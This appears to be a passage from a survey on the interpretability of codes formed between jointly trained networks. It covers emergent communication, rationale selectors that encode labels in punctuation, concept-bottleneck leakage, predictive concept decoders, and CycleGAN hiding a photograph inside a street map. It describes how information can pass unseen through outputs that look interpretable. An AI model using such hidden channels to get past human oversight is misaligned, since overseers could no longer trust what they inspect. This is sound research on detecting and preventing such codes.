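Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, tested whether people could understand a code that agents had invented. They trained the agents, without human data, on a game in which a lost child sends a symbol and a parent searches a grid. Each symbol was a prototype, one of a small set of learned points in a continuous space. The agents used nine prototypes, each for a different patch of the grid, and prototypes close together tended to refer to nearby patches. The comparison condition used "one-hot" tokens, which are all equally far apart, so their positions give no clue to their meanings.

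Karten and colleagues recruited 106 people online and excluded 30 for incomplete sessions or failed attention checks. Each participant played with an agent and had to work out what the symbols meant during the game. Teams needed 12.74 steps on average with prototypes and 13.64 with one-hot tokens. The advantage was statistically significant when the person played the child and chose which symbol to send (13.09 steps against 14.54), but not when the person played the parent and had to interpret the agent's symbols. Oversight depends on interpreting the agent's symbols, so the experiment supports prototypes less than the overall averages suggest. Karten and colleagues suggest that human parents may have kept exploring after an unhelpful message, whereas agents did not.

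In the second experiment, people drove a car through a junction among agent-controlled cars, while software translated the agents' messages into warning signs on a map. Drivers succeeded 80.1% of the time when the agents sent messages at the intermediate rate, compared with 74.6% at the full rate. This is evidence about how much information people can take in, but it doesn't show whether they could have read the code without the translation.

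People can also take part in forming the code. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (*Shaping Shared Languages*, 2025) taught 45 participants a made-up vocabulary, with words such as "watopo", for sets of coloured shapes. Thirty then played a naming game in pairs, and the other fifteen played it with the language model Llama 3 70B. One player named a set of shapes and the other had to pick it out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The players could change the words during the game. The model's weights stayed fixed, and it learned the vocabulary from examples in its prompt.

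Pairs of people improved from 52% in the first round to 80% in the last, while the mixed pairs reached 66%. When two copies of the model played, their words became longer and they often used one word for several meanings. Only 62% of their words were unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people. The mixed pairs' words were closer to those of pairs of people. *Searching for Structure* (2024), which reports an earlier experiment with models alone, found that passing a language from one model to the next made it more regular and easier for models to learn. It also strengthened the features that set the language apart from human languages.

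The score that Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured thus depended partly on human understanding, and the code moved towards the human participant. But each participant had learned the starting vocabulary and helped to revise it. The experiment did not include newcomers, who might have found the resulting code as puzzling as any other private code.

Codes between models can again become hard for people to read when no person takes part in the exchange. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models with similar architectures and training can independently develop codes that outside observers find hard to understand, and that the models often interpret them better than people do.

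## Writers and readers trained together or apart

Arbitrary codes may result as much from the order of training as from the task. If a writer and a reader are trained at the same time, each can adapt to the other's quirks. If the reader is trained first on ordinary examples and then frozen, the writer has to use the conventions the reader has already learned. Researchers have studied both arrangements in networks that teach by example and in networks that select the important words of a text. In both kinds of network, the researchers want to read the examples or selected words, not the networks' internal states.

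### A teacher and a student

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a teacher network to convey concepts to a student network. They suspected that the codes agents invent are hard to understand because researchers usually train all the agents jointly. A jointly trained teacher could show a giraffe to mean "dog", and the student would learn to read it that way.

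Joint training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a concept at random.
2. The teacher sees the concept and the student's latest guess, and outputs an example.
3. The student sees the example and guesses again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of examples.
4. Measure the student's error and adjust both networks to reduce it.

Best-response training uses the same networks and the same error, but in two stages:

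1. Train the student alone, on examples drawn at random from each concept.
2. Freeze the student, run the exchange between teacher and student, and adjust only the teacher.

In one task the concept is a rectangle and the examples are points. The student predicts the positions of the rectangle's left, right, bottom and top edges, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the true positions. In the first stage it sees ten random points from inside each rectangle, so it learns to guess rectangles that contain all the points. The teacher then has to convey each rectangle using only two points.

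Suppose the rectangle runs from 1 to 5 horizontally and from 2 to 4 vertically, and the student guesses the smallest rectangle around the teacher's points. The points (2, 3) and (4, 3.5) would give an error of 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25, while the opposite corners (1, 2) and (5, 4) would give zero. The trained teacher picked points close to opposite corners, although nothing required its points to lie inside the rectangle. It could use either diagonal and send the corners in either order, but a person can read all four versions the same way.

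Under joint training the student also inferred the rectangle from two points, but Milli and colleagues could not see how the points related to the rectangle. Four numbers define a rectangle, and two points also contain four numbers, so the teacher can encode the rectangle with any reversible rule. For example, it could send (top, −left) and (bottom, −right). The rectangle above would become (4, −1) and (2, −5). Both points lie outside the rectangle, but a student that had learned the rule would still recover it without error.

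The two-stage procedure follows a model of human teaching by Shafto and colleagues:

P(teacher picks example e for concept c) ∝ P(student infers c from e)^α

P(student infers c from e) ∝ P(teacher picks e for c) × P(c)

Here α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most informative examples. Each line depends on the other, and many teacher-student pairs satisfy both. Shafto and colleagues select one pair by starting with a teacher who picks at random among the examples that fit the concept. Best-response training runs one round from this starting point. Further rounds did not make the examples more interpretable.

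Milli and colleagues also tried joint training after the student had completed the first stage. They report in a footnote, without figures, that the result was no more interpretable than joint training from scratch. This is probably because the first stage only sets the student's starting weights. The joint error does not reward the student for reading examples as it did before, so the student can drift towards any code that works equally well. The same could happen after the warm starts used for natural language autoencoders, unless something else keeps the language from changing.

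The pattern was similar for other concepts. In one task, images varied in size, colour, shape and border, and a concept such as "red" fixed some of these properties. The intuitive way to teach "red" with two images is to make colour the only property they share, for instance by showing a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The best-response teacher's examples did this 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for the jointly trained teacher's. In another task, the concepts formed a hierarchy, like the one from apes down to orangutans. The best-response teacher always picked two images whose closest common category was the concept, while the jointly trained teacher did so at most 20% of the time.

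### Teaching people with the same examples

These comparisons depend on the researchers' own idea of an intuitive strategy, so Milli and colleagues also used the teacher's examples to teach people. In one experiment, 60 people saw two lines from a concept whose members cluster around two typical lengths, then rated how likely five other lines were to belong to it. They got credit for a concept only if all five ratings were on the correct side of the scale. The 30 people who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for the 30 who saw random examples. The best individual scores in the two groups were 70% and 20%, respectively. Many people seem to have assumed a single typical length, halfway between the two lines.

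In the other experiment, 80 people saw two images from a concept such as "red" and decided whether four new images belonged to it. They were right 76% of the time with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones. The differences in both experiments were statistically significant, which shows that the best-response teacher chose examples that help people. Nobody saw examples from a jointly trained teacher, so the experiments don't show how much joint training would have hurt.

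The participants' mistaken assumptions also limit the method. Freezing the student makes the teacher adapt to the student's expectations, which may differ from people's. Like channel randomisation, the method needs examples whose meaning is already known, and overseers lack such examples for facts they cannot check.

### Selected words as a code

Words already have meanings, so one might expect a network that communicates by selecting words from a text to be readable even after joint training. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced such a system in 2016. A selector reads a whole text and picks out a few words, called the rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. In a common form, both networks train on

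total loss = prediction error + λ₁ × |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ × number of switches between selected and unselected words

where s is the desired share. The second term keeps the rationale short and the third keeps it in a few continuous pieces. The attraction is that the predictor cannot have used a word that it never saw. But the selector has seen every word, and its choice can depend on all of them.

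Suppose the selector can already tell whether a review is positive. It could select a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor would soon learn the rule and classify every review correctly from a rationale that is as short as possible. The selector could also use position, selecting the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. When the selector and predictor develop a private code like this, researchers call it degeneration.

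In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that such codes can be the best solution to the joint objective. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and the objective penalizes every selected feature, the optimal selector picks at most one feature. With D features, the choice of which one to pick can distinguish D cases, which is enough to identify the label. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, a selector passed on a single pixel from each image, and the choice of pixel let its predictor identify the digit correctly 96% of the time.

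A selection can also mislead even when every item in it is relevant. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test shows whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts their risk of death. The selector can pick the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever picking the blood test. The predictor can infer the blood result from that choice, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that the blood test mattered.

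### A third network for the unselected words

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, looked for degeneration in sentences about the appearance of beer. A classifier that read all the words judged 82.3% of held-out reviews correctly. They also trained a selector and a predictor together, penalizing the selector for choosing more than a fifth of the words or more than three separate pieces. This pair judged 76.4% correctly, and the selector tended to pick colour words. It chose only "dark-brown/black color" from a review that praised the beer's huge tan head and thick lacing.

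Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so a colour word is nearly always available as a symbol. Yu and colleagues suggest that the two models had assigned some colours to the positive label and others to the negative one, and they take the lower accuracy on new reviews as a further sign of this. The findings are suggestive but not conclusive, because colour is part of a beer's appearance and some colour words may have been real evidence for the label.

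Their remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out of the rationale. The selector's loss gains a term

penalty = max(0, error from selected words − error from unselected words + h)

so the unselected words must be less useful than the selected ones by a margin of h. A selector that picks only a comma now pays for leaving "pretty gross" behind. With the third network, accuracy on the same reviews rose to 80.4%, and the selector picked "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

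In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues also gave some selectors a label predicted from the full text, which makes a code easier to form. The first two columns in the table come from reviews that cover several aspects of a beer, where the selectors picked about 10% of the words. "On topic" is the share of selected words that fell within passages human annotators had marked as about appearance. The last two columns come from reviews of appearance alone.

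| System | Accuracy, several aspects | On topic | Accuracy, appearance only | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| With third network | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with third network | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that received a label gave the most accurate predictions and the worst rationales. The third network fixed most of the problem with those rationales but made little difference to the ordinary selector. Even in the best case, predictions from the unselected words were 73% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

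Two people outside the research team then judged reviews with the rationale hidden. They were right 63.5% of the time when the original pair had chosen the hidden words, and 58.0% when the improved system, which added a predicted label and a third network, had chosen them. The improved system had therefore left fewer clues. But the evaluators never saw the rationales, so the test does not measure whether people would have understood them.

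The third network checks only the words the selector leaves out, so the selector could pick both "pretty gross" and a comma, and the predictor could ignore the phrase and predict the label from the comma. For this reason, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, say the third network only partly solves the problem of selectors that encode the answer.

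### Competing selectors for each label

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead trained selectors to compete. For the label "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews and another picks words from negative reviews. A discriminator estimates which kind of review each selection came from, and both selectors are trained to make it attribute their words to a positive review. Another group of networks does the same for "negative".

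A punctuation code fails here because the rival can copy it. If the first selector always picks a full stop, the rival can do the same, since negative reviews contain full stops too, and the discriminator can only guess. Now suppose that "delicious" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The rival can select it at most 5% of the time, so the first selector gains by using it. In general, the rival's best strategy is to select each word with frequency

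min(frequency in the first selector's rationales, frequency in negative reviews)

The proof treats a review as an unordered collection of words that occur independently of each other given the label, which isn't true of real sentences. The method also allows choosing any word that is more common under one label, whatever the reason. If reviewers happened to like dark beers, "black" would be a good choice even in a review that praises something else.

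Chang and colleagues tested the selections on people, who saw only the selected words. For beer and hotel reviews, participants had to name both the sentiment and the aspect under discussion. Guessing would get both right 16.7% of the time. The competing selectors beat the alternatives in almost every comparison. They did worse on the aroma of beer, where 50.3% of the words they selected matched human annotations, compared with 70.5% for the original method. Chang and colleagues think this may be because the annotated passages often mix praise and criticism.

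People could also understand the words selected for the wrong label. In reviews of hotel cleanliness, these words convinced people of the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, though they were often about another aspect of the hotel. The words had their ordinary meanings but still gave a false impression of the reviewer's verdict.

### Correlations that the selector creates

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain how a code can start even when the data contain no misleading correlations. If 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops and commas, an untrained selector might by chance pick a full stop from 55 of the positive reviews and 45 of the negative ones. Full stops are equally common under both labels, but 55% of the selected ones now come from positive reviews. The predictor learns this correlation, which rewards the selector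 for picking full stops from positive reviews more often, and the correlation grows.

To support the argument, they trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words, without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these random selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% right from the same words, so the selections contained little evidence of sentiment. But the first predictor's accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews. It may have memorised its training data, as flexible probes do, so this experiment is weak evidence for a shared code.

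A more direct test uses an attacker, a network that selects words from a negative review so that the predictor will call them positive, and vice versa. A negative review should contain little real praise, but it does contain full stops, so the attacker can easily fool a predictor that treats a full stop as a positive sign. The attacker often fooled ordinary predictors. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give each label a probability of 50% on the attacker's selections, and the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, close to chance.

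One worry is that this would teach the predictor to ignore honest evidence, since negative reviews sometimes contain praise. If a positive phrase appears in a share p₁ of positive reviews and p₂ of negative ones, and the attacker always finds it in the negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it is positive settles at

1 − p₂ / (2p₁ + 2p₂)

This is 75% when p₁ = p₂ and higher when the phrase is more common in positive reviews, so the prediction still shifts in the right direction.

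Liu and colleagues scored the rationales by F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the selector found. The attacker raised the original method's score in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points out of 100, though each comparison used a single training run. The remedy targets patterns that occur equally under both labels. It does not remove correlations already in the data, and earlier researchers had removed such correlations from the version of the beer reviews used in the experiments.

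### Pretrained language models

Most of this work used small networks trained from scratch. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, chose worse rationales than small networks did, even though pretrained language models understand text better. On reviews of beer aroma, the original method had an F1 score of 41.8 with a small one-layer network, 44.9 with three layers, and 32.0 with BERT.

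They then counted the reviews that BERT classified correctly from a nearly meaningless rationale. In 48% of test reviews, the rationale contained at most a fifth of the words that people had marked, and punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions made up at least 30% of it. In 12%, these made up at least half.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how BERT mixes information between words. Each layer adds context to every word's activation, and by the last layer the activations within a sentence are very similar. The selector then has difficulty telling an important word from a comma, while the predictor is powerful enough to learn whatever pattern results. They therefore select words in the middle layers, where the activations still differ, and discard irrelevant words in stages. They also train the predictor on the full text so it does not depend entirely on the rationales.

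With these changes BERT's F1 score doubled to 64.0, while its classification accuracy rose only from 84% to 85.5%, so a developer who watched accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the difference. The new selector found only 54% of the words people had marked, and it still trains together with the predictor.

### A predictor that never learns the selector's habits

Researchers still train writers and readers together. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) trains a selector and a predictor on a combined objective. Dingeto (2026) found that a writer and a reader of activation explanations, when trained jointly, developed private codes in all five runs.

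Jethani and colleagues break the link by training the predictor on random selections, in which each input feature has a 50% chance of inclusion whatever the input contains. The predictor can therefore learn about the label from the values of the visible features, but not from which features were selected. Like the student in best-response training, it learns to interpret the features before the selector can influence it. Even an ideal predictor trained this way could not reliably identify a handwritten digit from a single pixel.

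The same predictor can be used to evaluate other selectors independently. A new predictor fitted to a selector's own choices would not work for this, because it could learn the selector's code from those choices, just as a fresh probe can learn any of the picture codes for the weather.

Brinner and Zarrieß train their classifier on complete texts instead. The same network scores how much each word matters to each label, and training adjusts these scores so that the classifier recognises the label from the words scored as important and not from the rest. The classifier is never trained to do better on texts with words removed, so training does not push it to learn a code. The resulting rationales matched human annotations better than the rationales from earlier methods did, without training on the annotations.

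Jethani and colleagues had already objected to this kind of reader because a classifier that has seen only complete texts may respond unpredictably when most of the words are masked, and a selector might exploit those responses. Brinner and Zarrieß reduce the strength of unimportant words gradually instead of deleting them, which makes training smoother but still produces inputs that the classifier did not learn from. Training on random selections avoids this problem, but the predictor must then handle every possible combination of missing words.

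Neither kind of separate training makes the selection balanced. A selector can infer a label from a mixed review and pick only the phrases that support it. A person would understand every phrase but not know what the selector left out.

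## Concept layers inside a network, with and without human labels

A rationale repeats words from the input, so it cannot show what a network has inferred from them. To make such inferences readable, researchers train one layer inside the network to hold concepts that people have named. This is target training with human labels as the external target. The labels define what each number in the layer should mean, but the same numbers may also carry other information that the rest of the network uses.

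### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, join two networks in sequence. The first, g, converts an input x, such as an x-ray, into one score per concept, such as "bone spurs". The second, f, computes the answer from these scores alone:

concept scores ĉ = g(x)

answer ŷ = f(ĉ)

With linear heads like Dingeto's, the layer can still pass on other information, but here f receives only the scores. If a doctor notices that the model has mistaken a blemish on the x-ray for a bone spur, the doctor can correct the bone spur score and f will recompute the answer.

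Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two networks:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the human labels, and f learns to predict the answer from those labels.
- In sequential training, g learns first in the same way, and f then learns from g's scores.
- In joint training, both learn together on total loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

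The models were tested on 36,369 knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis using ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the joint model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a root mean square error of 0.418 grades compared with 0.441. On the birds, it was slightly less accurate, naming the wrong species 19.9% of the time compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% for the independent model. It got 3.1% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes fitted to the ordinary network got 9.3% wrong.

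### What a score of 0.83 can carry

Suppose a model gives "bone spurs" a score of 0.83 for patients with mild arthritis and 0.97 for patients with severe arthritis. Both scores count as correct because the label only distinguishes present (1) from absent (0). f can infer the severity from the score, but a doctor would see only two fairly confident reports of a bone spur.

Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

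leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c is the concept's yes-or-no value, ĉ is its score, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose half the patients with bone spurs have severe arthritis. Knowing that a patient has a spur then leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the arthritis is severe. If the score's decimals remove that uncertainty, the leakage is one bit.

Joint training does little to discourage this. When a concept is present, the usual concept loss is −ln(score), which is 0.19 for a score of 0.83 and 0.03 for 0.97. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 on the bird task, so this difference would add less than 0.002 to the total loss. The two networks can therefore learn to pass extra information through the exact scores without making the concepts any less accurate.

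In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both got 100% of the concepts and answers right. When the researchers replaced every score with the concept's true value, the λ = 0.1 model still matched a predictor trained on the true values, but the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 percentage points below it. Its f had come to depend on the scores' decimals, which the replacement erased.

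### Leakage with one concept, and with irrelevant ones

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model for each of the ten x-ray concepts, with only that concept in the bottleneck. They compared each model with a predictor that received the doctors' true label for the same concept. If the score carried only the concept, the model should do no better than this predictor, whose error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades across the concepts. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts, so joint training had turned a score for one symptom into an estimate of the disease. With independent training, the errors ranged from 0.58 to 0.79.

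Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the score for each bird concept. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg, even after independent training. One reason may be that Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same labels, so g could get the attributes right by recognising the species. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the mapping methods may not suit these models.

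Leakage can occur even when g and f are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained g on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using images that included no 4s or 5s. The true labels were therefore always "no" and carried no information. They then froze g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using g's scores. f was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still varied from image to image, and the variation followed the main way the images differed. Since g had never trained with f, the two could not have developed a shared convention. Like a fresh probe, f used information that was already in the scores.

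Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, each of which divided the images by a random plane through the space of possible pixel values. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
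| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model can thus predict well from concepts unrelated to its task, so good predictions are no evidence that the concepts matter. The middle column also shows that enough yes-or-no values can together contain a lot of information about an image.

In a further experiment, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but g received labels for only two of them. Knowing these two allows at most 75% accuracy, because they settle the answer only when they agree, which is half the time. The joint model exceeded 90%, so its two scores must have carried information about the third fact. Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled number to represent the third fact. The labelled scores still carried some of the information about it, and the extra number did not match it consistently across runs. Part of this inconsistency may be a reversed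 scale, since no label determined which end meant "yes".

### Removing the extra information

The simplest remedy is to make the concepts hard by passing f a 0 or a 1 instead of a score. Park (2026) tested this in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. On photographs from 100 categories, the accuracy of models with hard concepts fell to 1%, which is exactly chance.

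The comparison model took its concept labels from CLIP, a network that rates how well a caption fits an image, and passed on continuous scores. Its accuracy was 65.3% with shuffled labels and 64.8% with the right ones, so the concepts' meaning contributed almost nothing. Park had to switch off a filter that would normally have discarded all the shuffled concepts, so a developer would have noticed labels this bad. But even with the right labels, setting 50 concepts to their true values lowered the model's accuracy on a ten-category task from 86.7% to 77.8%.

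Hard concepts reduce accuracy somewhat. In Park's comparison, hard models scored 38.0% on the 100 categories and soft ones 39.3%, and the gap on birds was smaller. Park more than made up the loss, reaching 40.0%, by modelling which concepts tend to occur together. If a user corrects "earrings", for example, the model also raises its estimate for "necklace".

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead adds a network to predict the internal representation of each concept from the concept's true value. If two patients with bone spurs have different representations of that concept, the network cannot predict both from "yes", so training the model to make its representations predictable removes the difference.

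Developers can also measure leakage directly. For each concept, Parisini and colleagues calculate

concepts-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The result is the extra information that the score carries about the answer, as a share of the answer's entropy. Across eight datasets, this measure had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when the researchers corrected their concepts. A low value is reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for one design, and explains that this design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

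*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating all leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. The paper calls leakage benign if correcting the concepts still improves the answer, and proposes training models to answer well when a user has set all the concepts to their true values.

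This argument is persuasive for a user who wants accurate answers that improve with correction, but weaker for someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model might encode that information in the score for tumour grade. Even if corrections to the grade worked well, the clinician would not learn that the spread of the cancer had influenced the recommendation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. But a model limited to hard concepts would at least reveal that the list was incomplete, because its accuracy would suffer.

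### Concept layers in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text. For classification, ChatGPT listed concepts for each category, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A smaller model rated how well each concept fitted each text, and these ratings served as labels.

One step in this procedure leaks the correct answer into the concept labels. Sun and colleagues set a concept's rating to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different category from the text. If a positive review complains about the prices, its label for "overpriced" becomes zero, so the network learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". On restaurant reviews, this step raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary network's. Leakage measures that compare scores with labels would not detect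 this, because the labels already contain the answer.

When Sun and colleagues deleted the "overpriced" concept, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found a complaint about price in 79% of those reviews. The rest may be ordinary errors, or cases where the concept's score reflected a more general dislike. Human raters gave the concepts an average of 4.12 out of 5 for how well they matched the texts that activated them most, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method. However, a concept is most obvious in those texts, so this test is unlikely to reveal what else its score reflects.

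A concept layer alone isn't enough to generate text, because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore add a side channel, an unlabelled layer that runs alongside the concept layer. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel makes it impossible to change one concept in isolation, since the same information may also pass through the side channel. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this with adversarial training. They train a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the side channel, while training the side channel to make the classifier fail.

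They trained Llama 3 8B this way on four datasets, with each dataset's categories as the concepts. To test whether the model used a concept, they set its value high, generated text, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy with / without adversary | Successful steering with / without adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% |
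| Restaurant reviews | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% |
| News topics | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% |

The concepts were equally accurate with and without the adversary, but without it they had little effect on the text the model generated. The adversary can remove only information about the listed concepts that a linear classifier can find. All other information the model needs still passes through unlabelled numbers.

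### Predictive concept decoders

Labels limit these methods to concepts that somebody has thought of. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses no concept labels. It trains an encoder and a decoder together while the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stays frozen, so training shapes a message about the activations without changing the activations themselves.

The encoder stores 32,768 directions in the space of activations and treats each as a concept. For the activation h at each token, which is a word or part of a word, it computes

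message = W₂ × TopK(W₁h + b)

W₁h + b gives every concept a score, TopK keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ converts the result into input for the decoder. The decoder is a copy of the target model with a small set of additional trainable weights.

Most of the training uses ordinary web text, cut into passages of 48 tokens:

1. The target model reads the first 32 tokens.
2. The encoder converts the activations from tokens 17 to 32 into a message.
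3. The decoder, which sees only the message, predicts the last 16 tokens one at a time. It sees the correct earlier ones as it goes.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the correct tokens more probable.

The continuation of the text stands in for the target model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues also tried having the decoder match the target model's own predictions, but the readability of the concepts then stopped improving sooner. After this stage, they freeze the encoder and teach the decoder to answer questions about the target model, such as what it assumes about a user's marital status.

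This objective does not require a concept to correspond to anything a person would recognise. Limiting the message to 16 concepts makes it shorter to inspect, but there are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768. That leaves ample room for a private code at every token, even without the scores.

Huang and colleagues therefore measured readability separately, in two ways. For judged interpretability, one language model describes a concept from the passages that activate it most, and another uses only that description to predict where the concept will be active in new passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over 400 concepts. For coverage, they check how well the best single concept distinguishes two values of a user attribute, such as marital status, and repeat this for each attribute.

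As training increased from 18 to 144 million tokens, the decoder's loss fell steadily. But judged interpretability levelled off, and coverage fell between 36 and 72 million tokens.

One cause was that concepts died, meaning that they never reached the top 16 for any token. In the run with 72 million tokens, this happened to nearly a third of them. Huang and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to revive them. It applies to concepts that have not been active during the last million tokens. For each activation h, it selects the 500 inactive concepts that are closest to becoming active and adds

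auxiliary loss = −(ε / 500) × sum of (wᵢ · h) over the selected concepts

where wᵢ is the direction of concept i and ε is 0.0001. Reducing this loss turns each wᵢ towards h, which makes the concept more likely to be active in similar contexts. With it, over 90% of the concepts stayed active at 72 million tokens, and both judged interpretability and coverage rose with more training.

The auxiliary loss improved readability even though it only rewards concepts for being active, so much of the earlier decline probably came from losing concepts rather than from drift towards a private code. But both measures levelled off again after about 100 million tokens. To find out why, Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which have a similar encoder but learn to reconstruct the activation itself. With 50 active concepts, these kept improving and overtook the predictive concept decoder. Autoencoders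 trained instead to preserve the target model's predictions levelled off as the predictive concept decoder had, so the objective seems to be the cause. They suggest that predicting text may be too easy a task.

The concepts that were easiest to read were not the most useful to the decoder. Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with their best sparse autoencoder, froze it, and trained a decoder on its concepts. That decoder answered questions about users poorly, while the decoder trained together with its encoder did much better.

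A concept's readable description may also differ from the information the decoder gets from that concept. In one example, the decoder had to infer that the target model represented the user as male. The relevant concepts had descriptions such as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". The decoder could infer the user's gender from these concepts, but a person reading the descriptions might conclude that the conversation was about someone named Jeff.

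Huang and colleagues use the descriptions to check the decoder's answers. They gave the target model 50 harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. The decoder attributed the refusals to legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts, which they take as independent support for the decoder's explanation. That description also mentions full stops, so the evidence would be more convincing with a comparison to harmless requests.

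They argue that the concepts would be readable by design if a person took the decoder's place, and they call the decoder a "(very rough) proxy for the human". But the decoder learns what each concept stands for over millions of examples, like a partner in a signalling game, while a person has only the descriptions. Language models, not people, wrote and scored those descriptions.

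## Information hidden in outputs that a second network must turn back

A predictive concept decoder's message is a set of numbered concepts, so a person can see that it needs interpreting. Two networks trained together can also hide a private code in an output that looks complete and ordinary. The best-known example comes from image-translation networks. Training changes both networks' weights, but the score depends only on the images they produce, which contain the code.

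### A photograph inside a street map

CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image without any examples of matching pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, and training penalises F and G when their images look fake. F and G are also scored on the round trip:

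cycle loss = average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The bars denote the distance between two images. The cycle loss is meant to make the map depict the same place as the photograph, because G must reconstruct the photograph from the map alone.

A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Photographs that differ only in the colour of the roofs or the position of the trees should all give the same map, so an ordinary map would not contain enough information for G to reconstruct the original photograph. Yet G returned a nearly identical photograph, even for places that were not in the training data. In one case, G reproduced every dot in a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed solid grey there.

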